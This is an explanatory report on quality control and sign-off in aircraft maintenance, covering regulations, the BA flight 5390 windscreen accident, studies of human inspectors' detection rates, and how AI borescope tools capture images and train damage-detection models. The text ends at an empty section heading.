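# AI-supported quality control in aircraft maintenance: technicians, human oversight and safety assurance

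## How aircraft maintenance is inspected and signed off

Aircraft maintenance keeps aircraft and their parts fit to fly. It includes servicing them, checking them for damage, repairing or replacing worn parts, and recording the work. Approved companies called maintenance organisations do this for airlines, and many airlines run their own. Throughout the process, technicians inspect both parts and finished jobs, deciding for example whether a nick in an engine blade is acceptable or whether a colleague did a job properly. AI tools now examine photographs and video of these parts and jobs and propose findings, but a person still judges the findings and signs for the work.

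One of those two kinds of inspection checks the condition of the aircraft, including cracks, dents, corrosion and burnt coatings. Flying causes this damage, much of it grows slowly, and the manufacturer usually publishes a tolerance limit for it, which is the largest damage of a given type allowed at a given place on a part. The other kind checks the quality of the work, including whether the technician fitted the right bolt, closed every panel and removed every tool. A wrong bolt is a maintenance error rather than wear, and it may fail on the next flight. A camera system that measures cracks well may be no use for spotting a missing washer.

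### From work order to signature

In a borescope inspection of an airliner engine, a technician passes a thin camera probe through small ports in the casing to see the blades inside without taking the engine apart. The manufacturer recommends what to inspect and how often. The airline, or a company that manages airworthiness for it, works these recommendations into a maintenance programme, keeps count of flights and hours, and sends the maintenance organisation a work order when the inspection is due.

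In the European Union, a maintenance organisation works under rules called Part-145, much of which was revised in 2021 (Official Journal of the European Union, 2021). It may start work only when it has the necessary tools, materials, manuals and people, and its planners must allow for fatigue when organising shifts. It copies the manufacturer's instructions onto work cards, or refers to them precisely, and divides long or complex tasks into stages so that the record shows the whole task was done.

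The technician opens the engine cowling, removes the port plugs and turns the engine slowly so that each blade passes the camera. If a blade has a nick in its front edge, an inspector, a technician qualified to judge whether a part meets the written limits, measures the nick and compares it with the limit for that spot. The inspector then decides whether to accept the blade as it is, repair it or reject it, which is called sentencing. If the damage requires work that nobody ordered, the maintenance organisation must seek agreement from whoever manages the aircraft's airworthiness before doing it.

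After the technician refits the plugs and closes the cowling, the inspection turns from the blade to the maintenance work itself. Somebody must check that the aircraft is clear of tools and loose parts and that every panel is back in place. If the task was critical, meaning a mistake in it could directly endanger the flight, the organisation must also apply what the rules call an error-capturing method, such as a second person's inspection or a functional test.

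The last step is the release to service, a signed statement that the maintenance was done properly. Only certifying staff may issue it. The organisation assesses them and authorises them to sign on its behalf. An engine removed from the wing and sent to a workshop gets its own release certificate. The organisation keeps the detailed records for three years.

### What the signature means

Under Part-145, the certifier must have verified that the organisation properly carried out all the ordered maintenance and that there are no known non-compliances that endanger flight safety. *Annex II to ED Decision 2022/011/R* (2022), guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), explains that a release covers the agreed work. The standard wording calls the aircraft ready only "in respect to that work". A release after a borescope inspection, for example, does not vouch for the landing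 gear. Nor does a release necessarily mean that the aircraft is airworthy. Whoever manages the aircraft's airworthiness must ensure that before each flight. The maintenance organisation is also not responsible for hidden faults that nobody would expect the ordered work to reveal.

American airline rules divide the responsibility in much the same way. Under the eCFR's *Maintenance, Preventive Maintenance, and Alterations*, as it stood in August 2026, the airline is primarily responsible for the airworthiness of its aircraft, even when it hires somebody else to do the maintenance. The airline's release must certify that the work followed its manual, that an authorised person inspected every item requiring inspection and found the work satisfactory, that no known condition makes the aeroplane unairworthy, and that the aeroplane is safe to operate so far as the work is concerned (Code of Federal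 Regulations, 2024). A certificated mechanic or repairman signs the release.

The third item on the American list covers the whole aeroplane. But both systems limit this assurance to "known" problems, so a signature covers what people found and reported, which makes the quality of the underlying inspections very important. Both systems also assume that an authorised person signs. Whether an AI system could ever sign instead is a separate legal question.

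These rules are still changing, but recent changes have kept the basic arrangement. EASA's *ED Decision 2026/002/R* (2026) adapts the guidance to electric, hybrid and other unconventional aircraft. The United Kingdom, which kept Part-145 after leaving the European Union, amended its release rule in 2025. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's (CAA) *145.A.50 Certification of maintenance* still requires authorised staff to issue a release after any maintenance and before the next flight.

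### Ways of looking for damage

Maintenance programmes prescribe inspections of different intensity. In a general visual inspection, the inspector looks over an area for obvious damage, such as a dent, a leak or a missing fastener, usually from within arm's reach and in ordinary hangar light. A detailed visual inspection concentrates on one item, such as a fitting. The inspector uses a strong lamp, and often a mirror and magnifying glass, and may have to clean the surface or remove parts to reach the item. A borescope lets the inspector see into spaces too tight for the inspector's head, but its field of view is narrow, and size and depth are hard to judge from the picture.

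Non-destructive testing finds flaws that the eye cannot see, without damaging the part. In eddy-current testing, a coil induces small electric currents in the metal, and a crack disturbs them because they have to flow around it. Ultrasonic testing sends sound pulses into the part and detects echoes from inside it. X-ray images show differences in thickness and density. Thermography uses heat images to find places where heat spreads unevenly, such as where the layers of a composite panel have separated. Each method works only for certain materials and kinds of flaw, and a person must still interpret the results.

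Inspections are repeated because a fatigue crack starts too small for any method to find and grows a little with each flight. Inspectors have to find it after it becomes detectable but before it reaches the critical length, at which the part can no longer carry its load. If a crack takes 6,000 flights to grow from detectable to critical, inspecting every 6,000 flights gives one chance to find it, while inspecting every 2,000 flights gives about three. Engineers therefore set the interval at a fraction of the growth time. A method that finds smaller cracks allows a longer interval because it can detect a crack earlier in its growth.

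The scheme assumes, somewhat questionably, that a crack missed at one inspection has a fresh chance of being found at the next. If an inspector missed it because it lies in a dark corner behind a bracket, the next inspector will have the same difficulty seeing it.

An inspection can miss a real defect, such as a crack or a wrong bolt, or raise a false alarm by reporting a defect that is not there. A miss leaves the danger on the aircraft, while a false alarm wastes time and money, sometimes a great deal of both if it takes a sound engine out of service. Inspectors who report every faint mark miss fewer defects but raise more false alarms than those who report only defects they are sure of. Skilled inspectors make both errors often enough that repeat inspections are necessary.

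### Inspecting the work: British Airways flight 5390

On 10 June 1990 a British Airways BAC One-Eleven left Birmingham for Malaga with 81 passengers. As it climbed through about 17,300 feet, the left windscreen blew out and the escaping air pulled the commander halfway out of the aircraft. Cabin crew held on to him while the co-pilot landed at Southampton, and everybody survived. *Report on the accident to BAC One-Eleven, G-BJRT over Didcot, Oxfordshire* (1992), by the UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB), traced the blowout to the bolts a shift maintenance manager had used when he replaced the windscreen 27 hours before the flight. Of the 90 bolts, 84 were about 0.026 inches too thin and the other six were 0.1 inches too short.

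The shift was short of people, and the manager personally replaced the windscreen between about three and five in the morning. The manager took an old bolt to the store to match it, without looking up the part number in the parts catalogue. The old bolt was the wrong type, slightly too short, although bolts like it had held the previous windscreen for four years. The stores supervisor mentioned the correct part number but did not insist on it. The store had only four or five of the short bolts, so the manager drove to an unattended parts rack in a poorly lit area under the airport pier and matched the bolt by eye. The bolts picked there were thinner than the correct ones but had the same thread pitch, so they engaged in the nuts.

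As the manager tightened the bolts, the threads slipped, which felt much like the torque-limiting screwdriver releasing. The manager was stretching across the aircraft's nose with one hand over the bolt head and could not see which was happening. The small bolt heads also sat too deep in their recesses, next to the flush bolts of the other windscreen, but nobody noticed. The following night the manager changed a windscreen on another aircraft, saw that it used a different bolt, and put this down to a difference in modification standard.

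The same manager certified the work. At that time British rules required a duplicate inspection (the older name for an independent inspection) only for control systems and for "Vital Points", places where one faulty assembly could cause a catastrophe. The CAA did not apply that term to structures with many fasteners, and a waiver exempted older types such as the One-Eleven in any case. No rule required a cabin pressure test on the ground either. The AAIB concluded that an independent final inspection would very probably have found the error. British Airways' later check of its One-Elevens supports this. The airline checked every windscreen bolt head by eye, relying on the fact that the head of the thin bolt has 27 per cent less area, and found no other aircraft with the fault.

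Current European rules require an error-capturing method after every critical task, and each organisation must have a procedure for identifying which tasks are critical. EASA suggests accident reports as one source for identifying them. One error-capturing method is independent inspection. In the UK version of the guidance, CAA's *AMC4 145.A.48(c)(2) Performance of maintenance*, a qualified person who did not do the task checks that the assembly is correct, that everything is locked and that the system moves in the right direction. On flight controls, the inspector examines every disturbed part, then the whole system through its full range, and checks any software that is part of the task. The inspector attests to the result but does not issue the release. The person who did or supervised the task keeps full responsibility for it and signs after the inspection. The work card should identify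 both people.

The guidance has an exception that bears directly on the Birmingham night. When only one person is available, that person may reinspect their own work, but only in unforeseen circumstances. A shift does not qualify if the organisation assigned no suitable second person to it. Under the American rule, which has no such exception, nobody may perform a required inspection of an item they worked on. The airline's list of required inspections must include work that could endanger the aircraft if done badly or with "improper parts or materials". Airlines must also keep the inspection function separate from the rest of maintenance. Only supervisors in the inspection unit, or the manager above both functions, may overrule an inspector, which protects inspectors who hold up a departure.

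### Quality control and quality assurance

Quality control examines the product, such as a blade, a windscreen or a closed panel. Quality assurance examines the system that produces the work, including whether the procedures, training, staffing and checks are good enough to keep errors rare and catch those that occur. An independent inspection is quality control, while an audit of whether people actually carry out their independent inspections is quality assurance. Likewise, an AI tool's check of a photographed bolt is quality control, and a yearly review of how many wrong bolts it let through would be quality assurance.

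British Airways' quality checks had weaknesses before the Flight 5390 accident. The airline relied on staff to report deficiencies as they met them, backed by monthly samples of finished work, a paperwork audit every six months and an auditors' visit every two years. Seven of the samples from before the accident raised 65 deficiencies, all minor. The last audit visit, two years earlier, found a high standard, and a half-day visit by the CAA in 1989 detected no significant engineering problem. However, local managers sampled work for which they were responsible, and the system included no direct observation of how shift managers worked. The station tracked delays, repeated defects and similar figures, which are poor measures of whether staff looked up part numbers during a night shift.

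British Airways pointed to the manager's exemplary record and argued that the night was an isolated lapse. The AAIB disagreed, mainly because the manager, when shown the complete list of errors, still had an explanation for each of them, which suggested that the poor practice was habitual. Investigators also noted that industrial studies had found several hundred near misses for each serious accident, so poor practice can go on for a long time before anything happens. This seems right, and it makes a clean record weak evidence that a maintenance system is sound. Current rules require more than a clean record. An EU organisation must have people responsible for monitoring compliance, and a US airline must continually analyse how well its inspection programme works and correct its deficiencies.

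### How much harm maintenance error does

There is no good running count of maintenance errors. The Royal Aeronautical Society's *Development of a Strategy to Enhance Human-Centred Design for Maintenance* (2022) cites data from the statistics company Statista in which "faulty workmanship/maintenance" accounts for 14 per cent of aviation insurance claims worldwide between 2013 and 2018. That is a share of the number of claims, not of their value or of accidents or deaths, and the period ended eight years ago. The society tried to establish what these errors cost the industry but could not obtain accurate data.

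It did find figures from a large UK engine manufacturer, which in 2010 analysed 15 years of service data on about 2,000 engines. Human factors in maintenance had contributed to 12 per cent of reliability events and 9 per cent of safety events, at an estimated cost of $67 million. The estimate covered events such as diversions and in-flight engine shutdowns but excluded the associated maintenance costs. The figures cannot be taken to represent the industry because they cover one manufacturer's engines, but they do come from a known population.

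Older counts suggest the problem was growing around the time of flight 5390. The CAA's *Human Factors in Aircraft Maintenance and Inspection* (2002) cites a tally of serious accidents and incidents involving "maintenance concerns" among Western operators, which rose from 17 in the first half of the 1980s to 28 in the second half, while traffic grew by 22 per cent. Besides maintenance errors, the tally includes design faults that maintenance staff had to manage, and better reporting may explain part of the rise.

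The Royal Aeronautical Society found no significant change in how common maintenance errors have been since 2011 in several databases of British and international occurrence reports, despite compulsory human factors training and new systems for reporting mistakes. The earlier studies it reviewed all placed installation errors among the three most frequent kinds. These are errors in the work, like the windscreen bolts, not damage that an inspector missed.

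## How inspectors find and judge defects, and how often they miss them

A release to service covers only the problems people found, so its reliability depends on how inspectors search, how they judge what they see and how often they make mistakes. Researchers usually divide an inspection into five stages. During set-up, the inspector collects the part, the instructions and the tools. During presentation, the inspector brings the surface into view, for example by turning the part on a bench or feeding a borescope past it. The inspector then searches for anything unusual, decides what each mark is and whether it is within limits, and responds by recording the result and sending the part on.

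Cabour, Ledoux and Bassetto (2021), in *A Work-Centered Approach for Cyber-Physical-Social System Design*, compiled this list from earlier research, which found searching and deciding to be the hardest and most error-prone stages. The stages are less orderly in practice. An inspector who stops to judge a mark must then resume the search at the right place. Colin Drury, an engineer who studied inspection for decades, called the work "ill-structured" because no procedure guarantees success and inspectors usually cannot tell during the task how well they are doing, including whether they have missed a crack.

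### Inspecting engine parts at a Canadian plant

Cabour and colleagues studied inspection work at an engine overhaul plant in Montreal to prepare for a project to automate some of it. They held 59 sessions with staff, totalling about 58 hours, and inspectors took part in 43 of them. The researchers first watched seven inspectors, whose experience ranged from under a year to more than ten years, without interrupting them. Later they asked inspectors to think aloud, and questioned them about how they had reached a decision and what else they might have done. In interviews, they also reviewed notes and recordings with the inspectors to identify habits the inspectors no longer noticed.

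The researchers then set up a more controlled version of the task. Two experienced inspectors recorded every defect on four fan blades and one turbine shaft, with its dimensions and their verdict. Three experienced inspectors thought aloud as they examined the blades, and one of them did the same for the shaft. Because the researchers already knew the answers, they could question each step, and they sometimes held back information to see how the reasoning changed. They also talked to people who work with the inspectors, such as planners, polishers and engineers.

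This is good evidence of what the work involves at one plant, for three kinds of part out of more than a thousand. It does not measure how often the inspectors were right.

Touch matters a great deal in inspection. The impact that makes a nick pushes metal up around its edge, while a dent pushes the metal sideways and usually doesn't raise it. The difference can be too small to see, so inspectors feel for it with a fingertip or a stylus. In one logged inspection, the inspector was turning a part under the spotlights when they noticed a spot and put a finger on it. Two minutes later they reported an impact with a sharp edge, "probably a nick". They then saw through a magnifying glass that the metal around the mark was raised, which confirmed that it was a nick.

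The tolerance limit depends on the type of defect, so of two marks with the same depth and width, one may be repairable and the other not. The researchers counted 16 types of defect that could occur on a single component. Limits are also tightest in critical areas. The inspector therefore has to establish the mark's location, type, length, width and depth before looking up the limit in the manual.

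Even then, inspectors need more than the limit to decide what to do. They look for polishing marks from earlier repairs, because each polish removes metal and the manufacturer limits how many times some repairs can be done. They also check which repairs are already planned for the part. If a planned machining step will remove the nick, ordering another repair wastes time and shortens the part's life. When a standard repair reshapes both sides of a part but only one side is damaged, inspectors add a note to the work card to leave the good side alone.

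Inspectors sometimes cannot judge a defect from the manual alone. An engineer on the automation project complained that it lacked criteria for some classes of defect, and a mark may also lie in a place that the standards do not define. A worn gauge can make the depth uncertain. Inspectors then ask colleagues how they handled a similar part, or ask a polisher whether an area can stand more polishing. They may try to remove a minor mark with sandpaper. They can also refer the part to the material review board, a committee made up mostly of former inspectors and quality technicians, which checks the part's history, consults the manufacturer and orders laboratory tests. That process is slow and expensive, so inspectors often ask a board member informally.

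Cabour and colleagues describe this as shared expertise that prevents unnecessary repairs, and it probably is. But advice given in conversation may leave no record, and a wrong answer remembered from an old case can spread in the same way as a right one.

Inspectors also judge whether damage happened in flight or during handling in the plant, based on the type of mark, its position and their knowledge of the engine. If it happened in the plant, they can warn the engineers. Much of this is tacit knowledge, which experienced people use but the written procedures do not contain. The article says tacit knowledge makes up as much as half of what inspectors use, an estimate taken from other researchers' earlier study of factory inspection.

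### Twelve inspectors and a retired Boeing 737

To measure how often inspectors are right, researchers need to know where the defects are. In early 1995 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had twelve working inspectors from four airlines examine the same aircraft. Floyd Spencer led the project at a US national laboratory, and the FAA's *Visual Inspection Research Project Report on Benchmark Inspections* (1996) gives the results. Each inspector spent two days on ten job cards, the task sheets that tell inspectors what to examine. Nine covered areas of a Boeing 737 that had made 46,358 flights before it was retired in 1991. The tenth covered 38.5 feet of test panels built like the riveted joints of a 737's skin, with cracks of known length growing out from under the rivet heads. All the inspectors had the same tools and worked at their normal pace while monitors took notes and filmed.

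The panels held 117 cracks long enough to show. One inspector mostly marked rivets instead of individual cracks. The other eleven each found between 22 and 77 of the cracks, so even the best missed about a third. They also each reported cracks at 2 to 40 of the 382 places that had none. These results are less bad than they look, because many of the cracks were shorter than manufacturers and airlines assume an inspector can see, and inspectors often said they would confirm a suspicion with an eddy-current test before any repair.

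Since a long crack is easier to see than a short one, a single miss rate says little without the sizes. Engineers use a probability-of-detection curve instead, which gives the chance of finding a defect of size *a*. A common form is

PoD(a) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b0 + b1 ln a)))

where ln is the natural logarithm and b0 and b1 are numbers that the analyst fits to a record of hits and misses. The curve rises from near 0 for tiny defects towards 1 for large ones without ever reaching it. It passes 50 per cent at a = exp(−b0/b1), and a larger b1 makes it climb more steeply.

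The FAA team fitted a curve of very similar shape to each inspector's results. One inspector had a 50 per cent chance of finding a crack 0.14 inches long and a 90 per cent chance at 0.24 inches. In the formula above, that corresponds to b0 of about 8.01 and b1 of about 4.08. With these values, the inspector would find about 20 per cent of cracks 0.10 inches long, 81 per cent at 0.20 inches and 96 per cent at 0.30 inches.

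For eleven of the twelve inspectors, the length at which detection reached 90 per cent was between 0.16 and 0.36 inches (4 to 9 millimetres). For the twelfth it was 0.91 inches (23 millimetres). A typical eddy-current inspection of the same panels had reached 90 per cent at about 0.10 inches. Because inspectors varied so much, a trial with a dozen of them could easily miss a worthwhile gain from a better lamp, a new training course or an AI tool. The group's median was 0.26 inches, and a second group of twelve would have needed a median below 0.19 or above 0.35 inches to be statistically distinguishable from the first.

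A detection curve also applies only to the task that produced it. When the team fitted one to the cracks on the aircraft, which lay in many kinds of structure, it estimated the length at which inspectors would detect 50 per cent of cracks as 4.5 inches, with a margin of error from 2 to 72 inches. Crack length explained very little about which cracks they found. Inspectors who did well on one task did not tend to do well on another. For example, the inspector with the worst result on the panels was among the best at finding the obvious flaws on the aircraft.

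### Failing to see and failing to recognise

The films let the researchers separate search errors from decision errors. If an inspector paused at a rivet and moved their head or the torch for another view, the researchers counted this as noticing something, and treated what the inspector did next as a decision. This measure is crude, because an inspector may notice a mark and dismiss it without pausing. The eleven inspectors whose films were usable paused at only 44 to 69 per cent of the cracked rivets. Two of them made no decision errors. The weakest at this stage reported only 44 per cent of the cracked rivets they had paused at, and the researchers suspected that the cracks in the panels did not look the way that inspector expected.

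On the aircraft, some inspectors stopped searching early. All twelve reported a fuselage frame that a crack had broken in two, but only three reported a clearly visible 0.7-inch crack about five inches above the break. One inspector moved on, remarking that the whole frame would need splicing anyway. That may well have been true, but moving on left the repair crew to find any damage the inspector had not reported.

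Expecting cracks in certain places helped inspectors find them but could also distract them from others. Most of the nine inspectors who found one pair of cracks knew the area as a chronic problem, and before looking at another such area, several inspectors said it would have cracks. But one inspector searched so hard with a magnifying glass for a crack they expected from experience that they missed a 1.5-inch crack three inches away.

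The job cards could have given every inspector the same knowledge. One card included a drawing of a typical crack, and the aircraft had a crack in exactly that place, partly hidden by other structure. Five of the twelve inspectors found it. Some inspectors used the cards only to learn which area to cover. The drawings were also hard to use, since at least one showed the structure from an angle that is impossible once the aircraft is assembled.

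### Sensitivity and willingness to report

In one task on the aircraft, eleven inspectors each checked 98 tie-clips, small metal fittings inside the cabin roof. Eddy-current testing had confirmed cracks in 24 of them. Each inspector found between 12 and 21 of the cracked clips (70 per cent on average) and raised between 1 and 12 false alarms on the 74 sound ones (4 per cent on average).

Both numbers are necessary, because anybody can find every cracked clip by reporting all 98. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for problems of this kind, treats each part as giving the inspector some amount of evidence of a defect. Defective parts give more on average, but the two ranges overlap, so the inspector has to choose a threshold above which to report. The measure of how well the inspector tells defective parts from sound ones, whatever the threshold, is

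d' = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

Hits are the share of defective parts that inspectors report, and false alarms are the share of sound parts they report. The function z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. It is 0 for 50 per cent, about 0.67 for 75 per cent and about −1.64 for 5 per cent. An inspector with 75 per cent hits and 5 per cent false alarms has a d' of about 2.3 (0.67 + 1.64), and the tie-clip averages give nearly the same value.

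An inspector can move the threshold without getting any better at the job. With d' still at 2.3, accepting false alarms on 20 per cent of sound parts would raise hits to about 93 per cent, and cutting false alarms to 1 per cent would lower hits to about 50 per cent. The crack panels had real cases of this. One inspector found 61 per cent of the cracks with 9 false alarms and another found 43 per cent with 3, which gives a d' of about 2.3 for the former and 2.2 for the latter. They were about equally able, and one was more willing to report. A colleague found 62 per cent but raised 40 false alarms, for a d' of only about 1.6. (These are rough figures, because the researchers counted hits by crack and false alarms by rivet.)

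The formula assumes that the evidence from sound and defective parts follows bell curves of equal width. Embrey's 1976 thesis on industrial inspection also covers a version without that assumption. For aircraft, a bigger limitation is that the formula leaves out search. An inspector who never looks at a rivet misses its crack at any threshold, so a low hit rate may call for a better search pattern rather than more willingness to report. *The Role of Visual Inspection in the 21st Century*, by See, Drury and colleagues, describes a model that combines search with decision. The model fitted the hits and false alarms in eleven data sets well, with a correlation above 0.8 in all but one.

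### Dirt and light

Blades come off the engine dirty, often with hard deposits along the edges, where the most serious damage occurs. In *Assessment of the Effect of Cleanliness on the Visual Inspection of Aircraft*, Aust, Mitrovic and Pons (2021) photographed twelve compressor blades before and after cleaning. Eight had real defects, such as nicks, dents and tears. Fifty inspectors, engineers and assembly workers from an engine overhaul company looked at the 24 pictures on a screen with no time limit and circled any defect they found, while a device under the screen recorded their eye movements.

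Participants judged 86.8 per cent of the clean blades correctly and 66.8 per cent of the dirty ones, so the odds of a correct verdict were more than three times as high after cleaning. The results do not support the belief, held by some in the trade, that deposits make damage stand out. Participants said they had trouble telling deposits from damage, and some wanted to rub the dirt off with a finger.

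Inspectors were not significantly more accurate than the other participants, although they were about one and a half times as fast and their eyes followed a more systematic path and went back less often. Confidence did not predict accuracy either. These results do not show that training is useless, because the photographs kept inspectors from touching and tilting the blade, as they do every day. Several of them complained about this. The results do suggest that an inspector's skill may not carry over fully to pictures, which AI tools use to present their findings.

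Brighter hangar light did not clearly help maintenance workers find cracks in a test with easy access. In a side experiment to the benchmark, the FAA team had 24 workers, half of them inspectors, look for cracks in the riveted panels under dim and bright hangar light, with two kinds of torch lens. They found between 45 and 49 per cent of the cracks in all four combinations, and none of the differences was statistically significant, probably because a torch a few inches from a rivet outshines the hangar lamps. The panels were bare metal at eye level, though, and the team cautioned that painted, dirty or complicated structures might give a different result. Poor light can also cause errors before any inspection, as when the manager on the Birmingham night shift matched windscreen bolts by eye under an airport pier.

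### Fatigue, night work and time

Inspection is tiring because it demands steady attention to surfaces where there is rarely anything to find. See and colleagues cite a recommended limit of two hours for continuous visual inspection, after which attention declines. They also list time of day, shift length, noise, temperature, training, feedback and pressure from others as factors that affect inspectors. The training company Sofema Online, in *Considering Human Factors Impact During Aircraft Inspection Tasks*, warns that inspection often happens at night and that long hours and disturbed sleep make it less reliable. This is very plausible, but the company gives no figures. Neither the 737 benchmark nor the blade study compared day with night, so their miss rates don't measure how much worse inspectors perform at night.

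Taking longer does not reliably make inspectors more accurate. The slowest inspector in the 737 benchmark would have needed about 1.8 times as long as the fastest to finish all the tasks. Time spent on the panels did not predict success there, although inspectors who worked slowly across all the tasks did find more cracked tie-clips. A simulated inspection experiment that the Flight Safety Foundation (1996) described also found no link between speed and accuracy, and neither did Aust and colleagues. In all these studies people could largely set their own pace, so the results don't cover the pressure of a waiting departure. The American nuclear regulator, the NRC, examined cases at two power plants where examiners using ultrasound had missed flaws that were obvious when somebody later reviewed the recordings. Specialists interviewed for that work said that time pressure makes examiners less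 reliable, as do inexperience, complex tasks and poor coordination.

### Rare defects

People find more defects when they expect them. The FAA team saw a small example by accident when the first six inspectors began the panel task with a large panel that had few cracks. They moved very slowly, apparently because they were unsure what they were looking for, and sped up after they found their first large crack. The monitors then changed the order of the panels for the other six inspectors.

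Defects are far more common in tests than in hangars. A quarter of the tie-clips on the 737 had cracks, and two thirds of the blades in the cleanliness study had defects, whereas an inspector may examine hundreds of sound parts before coming to a defective one. Suppose that one blade in 1,000 is cracked, and that the inspector detects 75 per cent of cracked blades and wrongly reports 5 per cent of sound ones. For every 1,000 blades, the inspector will report about 50 sound ones and, on average, 0.75 cracked ones, so only about one report in 70 is correct. An inspector who keeps sending sound blades for expensive checks has good reason to raise the threshold for reporting a crack, which leads to more misses. Drury, in his part of the article by See and colleagues, writes that in factories where only one item in a million is defective, visual inspection stops being effective and monitoring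 the process that causes the defects works better. Tests therefore probably understate the miss rate in routine work, although they also include smaller and harder defects than the maintenance programme requires inspectors to find.

### Where the "20 to 30 per cent" comes from

Articles about automated inspection often state that human inspectors make errors 20 to 30 per cent of the time. Cabour and colleagues, for example, take this figure from *Visual inspection* (2012), Judi See's research review for Sandia National Laboratories. Slides from Sandia (2014) also call such rates "common". The later article by See and colleagues traces the figure to a 1975 book on industrial quality control, edited by Drury and J. G. Fox. The article also gives a minimum error rate of about one in 1,000 for very simple accept-or-reject tasks.

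The figure is thus about fifty years old and sums up factory inspection in general. Its meaning has also changed. See (2015), in *Visual Inspection Reliability for Precision Manufactured Parts*, tested 82 inspectors of nuclear weapons parts. According to Sundaram and Zeid (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence-Based Smart Quality Inspection for Manufacturing*, the inspectors correctly rejected 85 per cent of the defective parts, against an industry average of 80 per cent. These are hit rates, and See found that the inspectors reached theirs only by scrapping many good parts. But Sundaram and Zeid also describe 80 per cent as the "overall inspection accuracy" of industry, which would include decisions on good parts.

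The old range of 70 to 80 per cent detection is roughly right for some aircraft tasks. Inspectors in the 737 benchmark missed 30 per cent of the cracked tie-clips on average, but individuals missed anywhere from 13 to 50 per cent, and most of them missed more than half of the small cracks on the panels. Aust and colleagues list detection rates from other studies that range from 42 per cent for aircraft cargo bays to between 57 and 98 per cent for landing gear parts under magnetic particle inspection, in which fine magnetic powder gathers at cracks. Because no single number describes human inspectors, a tool that detects more than 80 per cent of defects overall may still do worse on a particular part than the people it would assist.

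### What repeated inspections achieve

If each inspection has a 30 per cent chance of missing a crack, and the inspections are independent, the chance that three in a row miss it is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7 per cent. The chance falls further if the crack grows between inspections. On the curve worked out earlier, an inspector has a 50 per cent chance of missing a 0.14-inch crack. If it has grown to 0.24 inches by the next inspection, the chance of missing it falls to 10 per cent, and the chance of missing it both times is 5 per cent.

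Repeated inspections can miss more cracks than the average miss rate suggests, because some cracks are hard to find every time. Suppose inspectors miss 30 per cent of cracks on average, but one crack in five lies in an awkward place where they miss it 90 per cent of the time, and they miss the others 15 per cent of the time. After three inspections, about 15 per cent of the cracks remain undiscovered, almost all of them in the awkward places. That is more than five times the 2.7 per cent expected if each inspection had an independent 30 per cent chance of missing any crack.

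The 737 benchmark suggests that real cracks do differ this much. Apart from the most obvious flaws and those that the job cards pointed to, it lists 49 cracks that at least one inspector found. Nine of the twelve inspectors found each of the three easiest, while 13 of the 49 were found by only one inspector. Since the list leaves out any crack that all twelve missed, it understates how many cracks are hard to find. For such cracks, looking again with the same torch from the same position adds little. Changing the method, such as by using an eddy-current check or removing the bracket that hides the area, is likely to do more.

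## What the AI tools do, from image to proposed finding

An AI inspection tool works only with what a camera or sensor has recorded, so it cannot find a crack that a bracket hid from that device. Its advantage over a human inspector is that it can go through thousands of images without tiring and always gives the same answer for the same image. The most developed tools are for borescope inspections, in which an inspector may have to check hundreds of blades on a small screen. This software takes over much of the search for defects and part of the decision about them. Some versions also guide the camera and draft the report.

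### Getting a usable picture

In an ordinary borescope inspection, the inspector chooses the probe's angle and distance, so the pictures vary from one inspection to the next. Dean Rheaume, a sales director at the borescope maker Waygate Technologies, attributes this variation to differences of opinion about how to do the job and the time it takes to learn a new engine. He told Bjerregaard, in *New AI-Guided Engine Borescope Inspection Tool*, that it leads inspectors to miss damage and report things they should not, so that airlines remove engines too early. Rheaume was promoting a remedy, but his complaint is plausible, and it applies to software as much as to people.

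Some tools keep the camera in a fixed position. GE Aerospace's *Blade Inspection Tool* uses cameras fixed in the engine's ports while the engine turns. Rolls-Royce's *Harnessing the power of AI to deliver more Intelligent Engine inspections* describes a motorised turning tool that brings each blade into position and then signals the borescope to take the picture. Other tools guide the person holding the probe. In April, GE Aerospace (2026) and Waygate released templates for inspecting the first two stages of high-pressure turbine blades in GEnx engines. The templates lay an image over the live picture to show how the blade should sit, next to an example of the right view.

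A video of a turning engine contains many nearly identical frames of each blade. The software has to tell where one blade ends and the next begins, pick out frames that are sharp enough to use, and count the blades. Without the count, the results would not show that a blade never came into view. Software from Aiir Innovations, an Amsterdam company, counts the blades and analyses their speed, according to Aviation Week's *GE, Waygate Partner On AI-Powered Engine Inspections*. Speed matters because a blade that passes too fast may appear only in a few blurred frames.

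Poor image quality affects every later step. Glare from a polished edge can hide a nick or look like one, soot can cover a crack, and a blade outside the lamp's beam may be almost black. Rysiński and Jancarczyk (2026), in *Engineering Framework for Intelligent Vision Inspection Systems (EF-IVIS)*, report an experiment from general industry in which changing only the colour of the light, with the camera fixed, changed the system's detections and classifications.

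### How a detection model learns

The software finds damage with a detection model, a neural network that takes an image and returns boxes around suspect areas, each with a damage type and a score between 0 and 1. It learns from images in which people have drawn boxes around the damage and named each type. During training, a program compares the network's boxes with the ones people drew and computes the loss, a number that grows when a box is missing, misplaced or wrongly named. The program then adjusts the network's internal numbers slightly to reduce the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times.

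Ning, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A lightweight vision-based framework for automated aero-engine blade damage inspection*, trained a small model of this kind, with 1.3 million adjustable numbers. They had 1,720 images of engine blades with notches, cracks and ablation (surface burnt or worn away). They trained the model on 1,221 of these, going through the set 300 times, and kept the rest to check it. Cracks and ablation were rarer than notches, so they roughly doubled the number of those images by flipping, rotating and recolouring copies. Such copies help a model recognise the same crack at another angle, but they contain no new cracks. The researchers also shrank every picture from 1920 by 1080 pixels to 640 by 640, which left the thinnest cracks two or three pixels wide. Shrinking can erase finer damage before the model processes the image.

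The labels limit what the model can learn. For the software in Waygate's borescopes, GE Aerospace supplied inspection videos that yielded thousands of training images, and its specialists helped make sure the labels were right, according to Alhart (2024), in *GE Aerospace, Waygate Technologies to Deliver new AI-assisted Commercial Jet Engine Borescope*. Even specialists overlook things, as the inspectors of the retired 737 did. If they overlook a nick in a training image, the model learns to treat such nicks as background. If they overlook one in a test image, the test counts a false alarm when the model finds it and no error when the model misses it.

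A model trained on labelled damage also reports only the types in its labels. The detector built by Ning and colleagues has no category for a dent, so it will either miss one or report it as another type of damage. *Robust Online Aero-Engine Blade Defect Detection via Dual-Alignment Test-Time Adaptation* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) mentions an alternative from earlier work, in which researchers train a model on sound blades alone and have it mark whatever looks unusual. Such a model can catch unfamiliar damage, but it may also mark harmless stains. Both kinds of model can fail when the manufacturer changes the part. For example, a model trained on the old blade may report a new coating or pattern of cooling holes as damage.

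### What the threshold does

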